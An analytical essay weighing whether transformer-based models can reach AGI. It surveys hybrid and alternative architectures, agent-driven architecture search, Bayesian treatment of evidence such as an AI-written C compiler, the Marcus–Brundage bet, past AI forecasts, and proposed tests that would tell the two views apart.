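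Olmo Hybrid is an especially useful comparison because the Allen Institute for AI published the model, the training code and the logs. Merrill and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same settings as the institute's transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3's MMLU score and 35% fewer to match its loss on web text.

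The benefit for programming was much smaller. After pretraining, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code, 17.1 to 19.6. After further training on selected data, it scored slightly higher, 32.9 to 32.1, but it did no better on LBPP, a programming test that the institute had not used while developing Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 is also not the strongest possible baseline for long texts. Three-quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on the few thousand tokens before it, and the hybrid replaced exactly those layers. With the same method of extending the context, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a 64,000-token test and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better than either.

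The Chinese company MiniMax had a worse experience with hybrids. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model combined ordinary attention with a form of linear attention and looked as good as a full-attention model on the benchmarks of the time. At larger scale, according to MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, it had clear deficits in reasoning that combines several facts. The company later returned to full attention for its M2 model. It also tried sliding windows, which lowered the score on one 128,000-token task from 90 to 72, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

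MiniMax's linear layers did not use the delta rule, so newer hybrids may not have the same weakness. But its experience is a good reason not to trust small tests of a new architecture, especially on easy benchmarks.

K3 is the largest hybrid with published details. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot acknowledged at its release in July 2026 that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though newer models have since replaced both. These scores come from Moonshot AI:

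| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

The table shows that a model can come close to the leaders with ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. It can't show whether linear attention helped K3 or held it back, because the models also differ in data, compute and sometimes harness. Moonshot also reports that K3 wrote MiniTriton, a compiler for GPU programs, which matched or beat the established compiler Triton on the tests it supported. MiniTriton uses MLIR, an existing compiler framework, so K3 did not have to build every part. Still, a model evidently doesn't need ordinary attention in every layer to write a compiler.

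### Looped and recursive networks

Looped designs run the same layers repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition, has only 7 million weights. It starts with a puzzle, a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times using all three, then uses them to improve the draft. It repeats this process up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes without writing any text.

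Chollet and colleagues report that the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. That is remarkable for such a small network, but the leading models now score above 95% on the first test and above 90% on the second. The small model is also specialized for puzzles, whereas the leading models can do many other things.

ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, makes the architecture look less important. The model has 27 million weights and two connected modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other, and its designers attributed its success to this hierarchy. In *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize confirmed that the model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size gave a score within about five points. Repeatedly refining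 the answer affected the score much more than the hierarchy did.

Much of the score also came from training on altered copies of the example grids from the test tasks themselves. This doesn't reveal the answers, but it gives the network practice on each task that a person solving it would not have. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that later analyses credit the gains largely to recurrence. The Tiny Recursive Model, which dropped the hierarchy and did better, supports this.

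Pathway, a company that calls its design "post-transformer", claims a similar cost advantage. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Pathway's BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights, scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. The result comes from Pathway's own study, and a low score from a cheap model is weak evidence about AGI.

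Looped language models have reached a few billion weights. ByteDance's Ouro, from 2025, can run each token through the same layers four times, and its 2.6-billion-weight version reportedly matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so at equal compute its main advantage is that it takes up less memory.

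### Predicting representations instead of tokens

In LeCun's proposed joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the visible part of a video into vectors, and a second network predicts the vectors for the hidden part. A model that predicts every pixel has to predict details, such as how each leaf will move, that are mostly unpredictable and unimportant. JEPA's encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball. To plan an action, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

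Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, has about 1.2 billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not the source of any of its training data. It picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80% of attempts, compared with 10 to 15% for Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions. This is a good result for robotics, but the two systems differed in size and training data as well as method.

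*VL-JEPA*, a paper from Meta later that year, made a fairer comparison. It trained two models on the same images and text with the same image encoder. One predicted tokens, and the other predicted a vector for the meaning of the answer. The second did better with half as many trainable weights. This supports LeCun's claim about what to predict, at least for describing and classifying images and videos at small scale. The comparison didn't test long reasoning or programming.

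LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop such world models. It reportedly raised about $1 billion in early 2026 but does not appear to have published a comparison of its models with leading language models on general tasks.

### What ASI-ARCH found

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system of language-model agents that proposes new architectures, writes the code, trains the networks and uses the results to choose what to try next. The system ran 1,773 experiments, and the paper reports that it found 105 "state-of-the-art" linear-attention architectures.

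That label rests on a narrow comparison. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports a search with the same totals, says the 105 designs are those that beat DeltaNet, an early model with the delta rule. The best one improved on DeltaNet by only about one point, nearly three times Mamba-2's improvement of 0.34 points.

With so many attempts, some designs will beat the baseline by luck. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing five designs for larger tests, but the networks were still small. According to the newsletter AI Central (2026), the whole search took 20,000 GPU hours, or about 11 hours per experiment. Each experiment therefore probably used less than a millionth of the computation it took to train GPT-4.

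ASI-ARCH is therefore good evidence that agents can automate this kind of engineering, but it doesn't show that any of its designs would beat a leading transformer. People also chose the search area, linear attention, and the benchmarks that defined success.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) later improved on parts of this method. It used 16 GPT-6 Astra agents and compared their designs with a newer baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. Designs that needed more compute per token were trained on fewer tokens, so they couldn't win simply by using more compute. The agents searched with networks of about 150 million weights and scaled the best design up to 1.3 billion, which is still far smaller than K3.

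### Where does the transformer end?

People disagree about what to call these hybrids. In IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, an IBM product director calls a Mamba hybrid "a whole new type of architecture". *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* calls K3 a "Mixture-of-experts transformer". Merrill and colleagues call hybrids "a fundamentally different architecture", but also say that their new layers fit "seamlessly into the overall transformer architecture".

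The evidence can depend on whether hybrid models are called transformers. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) cites a survey in which the top ten models on every major benchmark were all transformers. If a hybrid like K3 later entered the top ten, it would be an exception only for someone who didn't count it as a transformer.

Critics can reasonably claim some vindication. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, dispensed with recurrence, and K3 brings it back in about three-quarters of its layers. If ordinary transformers stopped improving while hybrids went on to reach AGI, the critics would have been right that the original architecture lacked something necessary.

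The other reading is that developers have improved the transformer. K3 still passes vectors through a stack of layers, predicts one token at a time and learns through pretraining and RL. The savings are also modest. The 49% saving reported by Merrill and colleagues is equivalent to having about twice the compute, whereas Patel and Han estimated that better data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025. Chen and colleagues argue that a model needs both a compact running state and an exact record of the past. But they exclude chains of thought from that argument, and they accept that an agent can keep the exact record outside the model.

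The second reading fits the present evidence better, because hybrids have so far done similar things with fewer computing resources. They also lack the lasting learning that Goertzel and Sutton find missing. The delta rule updates S much as Google's Titans updates its memory, but S also normally resets for each new text.

If one of Meta's versions of JEPA led to AGI, LeCun would have been right about what networks should learn to predict, but the network would still be a transformer.

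## Which observations would tell the two positions apart?

An observation supports one view over another only if it was more likely under the first view than under the second. If critics of transformers expected an AI-written C compiler as confidently as supporters did, CCC shouldn't change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

### How much the compiler should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let S be the sufficiency view, I the insufficiency view and E the observation:

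P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) ÷ [P(S) × P(E | S) + P(I) × P(E | I)]

P(E | S) is the probability of the observation if the sufficiency view is true. Suppose someone is initially 30% confident in that view and puts P(E | S) at 0.9 for the compiler. If they put the compiler's probability under the insufficiency view at 0.6, their confidence should rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. If they put it at only 0.1, their confidence should rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

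How much CCC counts against a critic's position depends on the critic's argument. Under LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a project of this length had almost no chance of succeeding, so CCC is strong evidence against the formula. Goertzel objects that models don't learn from experience. Someone who agrees with him could still have expected agents with good tests to write a compiler, so CCC should hardly change that person's mind.

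The probabilities also depend on the date. Carlini, who ran the project, "did not expect this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026". So 0.9 may be fair for a compiler at some point, but it is too high for one by February 2026, even for someone who believes transformers alone can reach AGI. An event that is unlikely under both positions can still be evidence for one over the other, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. With 0.05 and 0.01, confidence would rise from 30% to 68%.

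The same calculation applies to failures. Late in the project, repairs to CCC kept breaking other features. If such a stall had a probability of 0.6 under the sufficiency view and 0.8 under the insufficiency view, the 39% probability of the sufficiency view would fall back to 33%.

Counting every AI-written compiler as new evidence of the same strength would also be a mistake. If five successes were independent, and each had a probability of 0.9 under one position and 0.6 under the other, they would raise the first position's probability from 30% to 76%. But once CCC existed, both sides had reason to expect ports of other compilers, so the TypeScript ports should change people's minds less than CCC did.

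Predictions that people wrote down in advance are better evidence of what each view implied, because it is easy to say after a result that one's theory allowed for it.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The most detailed prediction is a bet from 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

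The ten tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel.
3. Write engaging obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert.
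7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, under the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, under the same condition.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The systems may be adapted somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

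CCC is ten times as long as the code task requires, cost far less than the limit, and followed the rule against joining existing libraries together. But it had many bugs, and the agents had much more than a description to work from, since they could check their work against test suites and GCC. One success also would not show that they can do the task reliably.

No later project clearly meets the terms either. The closest is probably the version of make that Opus 4.8 agents wrote from the make manual. It has about 14,000 lines and handled random input well, but people had to find the features it lacked. The TypeScript ports started from existing code. Axon has a proof, but it covers only part of the compiler, and the language is small.

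The judges will also have to decide what "bug-free" means, since large programs written by people have bugs too. The prediction market Manifold has a question titled *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Its creator called the original wording untestable and added "reasonably". In July 2025 traders put the chance of a "yes" by the end of 2029 at 80%. A clearer standard would be a maximum number of faults found by a fixed set of hidden tests.

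Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. The books and screenplays look hardest. In late November 2026, thezvi quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who still found it very hard to get models to write good prose. Dan Hendrycks, however, called Google's newest model "great at writing". If Brundage loses both the books and the screenplays, he has to win all the other tasks, including the code and the scientific discoveries.

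The best candidate for a discovery is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. A day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct after checking it with several independent programs.

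The proof is therefore no longer in serious doubt, but it doesn't clearly meet the bet's condition of "little or no human involvement". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The judges would have to decide how much guidance the condition allows.

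The bet has almost 13 months left, and neither Marcus nor Brundage seems to have published a tally. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

The bet's terms allow any kind of AI system, so it can't settle the argument about transformers. Marcus also says in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* that Claude Code already uses symbolic methods. He could lose the bet and still say that neural networks alone had not been enough.

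### How earlier predictions have fared

In January 2022, LeCun predicted to the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, OpenAI's chat models could correctly say what happens to the object. His example may have entered their training data by then, but models also answer versions with other objects, which counts against his claim about what text can teach.

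At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. The prediction remains open, but the leading products still have language models at their centre, and nothing yet seems close to replacing them.

Chollet has a better record on a narrower question. When o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he predicted that it might score below 30% on the second version, even with a lot of computation. The o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. But newer models had passed 90% by September 2026, so o3's low score did not show a lasting limit.

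Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The prediction may have come true at his own company a few months late. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). That month Amodei also predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. The deadline is next month, and OpenAI's figures suggest he will miss it, because people often had to step in on longer research tasks.

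*AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025, gives a more detailed forecast in which AI increasingly automates AI research. In February 2026, its authors estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and they moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

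Todd scored many forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

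AI Forecast Ledger reports a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions correct. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the wrong ones include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Both results can be right, because a forecast that comes true six months late still counts as wrong.

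Mathematics was the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as difficult as the Riemann hypothesis was about 2054, according to Todd. One week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in about 2035, thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Terence Tao had said a month earlier that it needed "something beyond current AI". But in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

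Most of these forecasts were about speed, so they count against the critics less than they seem to. Someone can expect slow progress without thinking that transformers have a fixed limit. Tao's remark is more relevant because it was about what current AI could do, but he may have meant AI without a mathematician like Alpöge. Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), and outsiders can't check its architecture.

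Marcus did better with a prediction he says he made in 2024, that methods based on formal checking would help more in mathematics than in other fields. The weaker results on freelance work and open-ended research are consistent with this. However, many supporters of transformers expected the same thing, so it doesn't help much to tell the two positions apart.

Overall, the record favours people who expected fast progress. It is weak evidence about whether AGI needs something new, because hardly anyone on either side predicted whether transformers could do a specific task by a given date using a fixed set of methods.

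### Five tests

The following tests would do this more directly. Before each one, both sides should publish the probabilities they give to the possible results.

| Test | Sufficiency view expects | Insufficiency view expects | What could mislead | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New language:** agents write a compiler for an invented language and processor, and hidden tests judge it | Scores close to those for a familiar language of equal difficulty | Scores that fall sharply as the language becomes less familiar | The language may be a known one in disguise, or simply harder | Good: perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time |
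| **No outside checks:** agents repeat the CCC task without GCC or the test suites | More bugs and slower work, but newer models need the checks less | An early stall, and newer models that need the checks just as much | The model may remember public tests, and runs vary by chance | Good: about $240,000 at CCC's prices |
| **Learning on the job:** two copies of a model work on one project for six months, one with fixed weights and one with updated weights | Both copies keep improving at similar rates | The fixed copy stops improving and the updated one doesn't | A poor updating method could hide the benefit | Moderate: needs access to the weights |
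| **Another architecture:** a transformer and a rival get the same data, compute, later training and harness, then write a compiler | A small difference that stays about the same on harder tasks | A difference that grows as tasks become longer or less familiar | Unequal tuning, or a harness that suits one design better | Poor at full scale: probably tens of millions of dollars per model |
| **Largest project:** each new model makes the same number of changes to programs of increasing size | The largest manageable size keeps growing | Growth stops unless people improve the tests or tools | Programs of the same size can differ in difficulty | Good, if companies keep old models available |

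**New language.** The language should need a design that the model can't take from C. For example, every variable could keep all its past values, and a program could switch back to an earlier value. The processor could hold its working values in a queue instead of registers. The agents would get a complete specification and a simulator of the processor, but no internet access. The hidden tests should include random programs and programs with errors, because CCC did badly on both.

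Experienced compiler engineers should attempt the same task, along with a version for a more familiar language. If the engineers also do much worse on the unfamiliar language, the model's lower score would show only that the task is hard.

Suppose the probability of success on this test is 0.7 if the sufficiency view is right and 0.2 if the insufficiency view is right. For someone who starts out 30% confident in sufficiency, success would raise that confidence to 60%, and failure would lower it to 14%. This test is more useful than another C compiler because either result would change people's minds.

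To test how much outside checks matter, the same model should write a C compiler with both GCC and the test suites, with only GCC, with only the test suites, and with neither. In every condition, it could write its own tests from the C standard. Three runs of each condition would show how much the results vary by chance. At $20,000 a run, the twelve runs would cost $240,000. The judges would test the compilers on programs generated by Csmith and on other programs that the agents hadn't seen.

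If the agents fail without GCC, that alone wouldn't show they need a new architecture, since people also use existing compilers as references. Giving the task to both Opus 4.6 and a current model would be more informative, because it would show whether dependence on GCC is declining. A critic should expect the newer model to depend on GCC about as much as the older one.

A test of learning on the job would compare two copies of a model working on the same project. Both would keep notes and receive the same requests and corrections, but the developers would retrain only one, every week, on its own work. Each month, both copies would do new tasks that depend on what the project had taught them, and older general tests to check for forgetting. The copy that isn't retrained should get extra reasoning time to make up for the computing power used to train the other.

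If the updated copy did much better, that would support Goertzel and Sutton on the need for lasting learning, but not the claim that transformers must be replaced. If the two did equally well, the reason might be a bad updating method. The test should therefore use the best available method and first confirm that it works on a shorter task.

To compare transformers with another architecture, researchers could start with several small models of each and shorter programming tasks. If the other architecture's advantage grew steadily with model size, a larger test would be worth the money. Results from small models would still be weaker evidence than a full test, given MiniMax's experience with hybrids.

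One test would measure the largest program an agent can maintain. The programs should be unpublished and range from about 10,000 lines to a million. Each agent would make perhaps 200 requested changes, and researchers would use hidden tests to count the new faults each repair caused. The score would be the size of the largest program in which repairs caused, on average, less than half a new fault each. That limit is well below one new fault per repair, the rate at which progress stops.

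This test is closest to the point where CCC stalled. It has to run for years, which helps because the two views disagree more about the trend than about any single model. The harness needs to stay fixed, even if newer models would do better with a different one, so researchers could run each model in both the old harness and the best current one.

Companies could also provide useful evidence without a new experiment. When OpenAI released its mathematics manuscripts in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no generality. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, the procedure, the failure rate or the training data. Those details could help distinguish the two explanations. For example, a high success rate without Lean would count against the second.

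### Claims that no result could refute

Both sides sometimes state their view in a way that fits any result. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that even impressive success at tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is right about any single test, since a system could have memorised the answers. But if no set of results could be sufficient, the claim that models have no real understanding can't be tested.

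Someone who calls models "stochastic parrots" no matter what they do isn't making a prediction either. The phrase dates from 2021 and describes models that string words together without understanding them. Aaronson (2026) used it as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain the joke to readers who took it seriously.

Critics can make the claim testable by saying what a lack of understanding would cause. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention flexibility and transfer to new situations, both of which can be measured. For example, a critic could predict that agents will lose at least half their score on the compiler task when the language is new, while engineers will lose much less.

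The claim that successful agents are really neurosymbolic has a similar problem. If a critic credits every success to the tools and blames every failure on the network, no result can count in favor of transformers. The critic should say in advance which tools are allowed. If an agent with only a command line, a compiler and its own tests then succeeds, the critic can't object to those tools afterwards. The critic could also name a symbolic component that current agents lack and predict which tasks will remain impossible without it.

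AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears* complains that Marcus won't name a result that would make him admit he was wrong. His bet with Brundage partly answers the complaint, because both men agreed that success on eight of the bet's tasks would be strong evidence of generality. He would answer it more fully if he also said which result would change his mind about neural networks.

Supporters make the same mistake when they answer every failure by saying that more scale will fix it. No model's failure can refute this, because someone can always propose a larger model. A testable version would specify the failure, the amount of compute and a date. For example, a supporter could predict that a model trained with ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and run in the same harness, will maintain a million-line program by the end of 2028.

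Another version is that present methods will reach AGI with a few innovations. In a discussion with the team behind *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, a questioner described the current approach as "plus or minus some innovations". The reply was that the idea of a fundamental limit on transformers "has taken repeated hits". That is fair, but the two positions no longer disagree if the innovations can include a new way of learning. As with RL, supporters should say in advance which methods count as present methods.

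In 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted AGI within a couple of years but said it would still be "jagged", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Anyone defending the prediction could use that word to excuse any particular failure. But he also said that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Someone could test that claim in 2028 by drawing a random sample of such tasks and counting how many the system completes as well as a competent worker.
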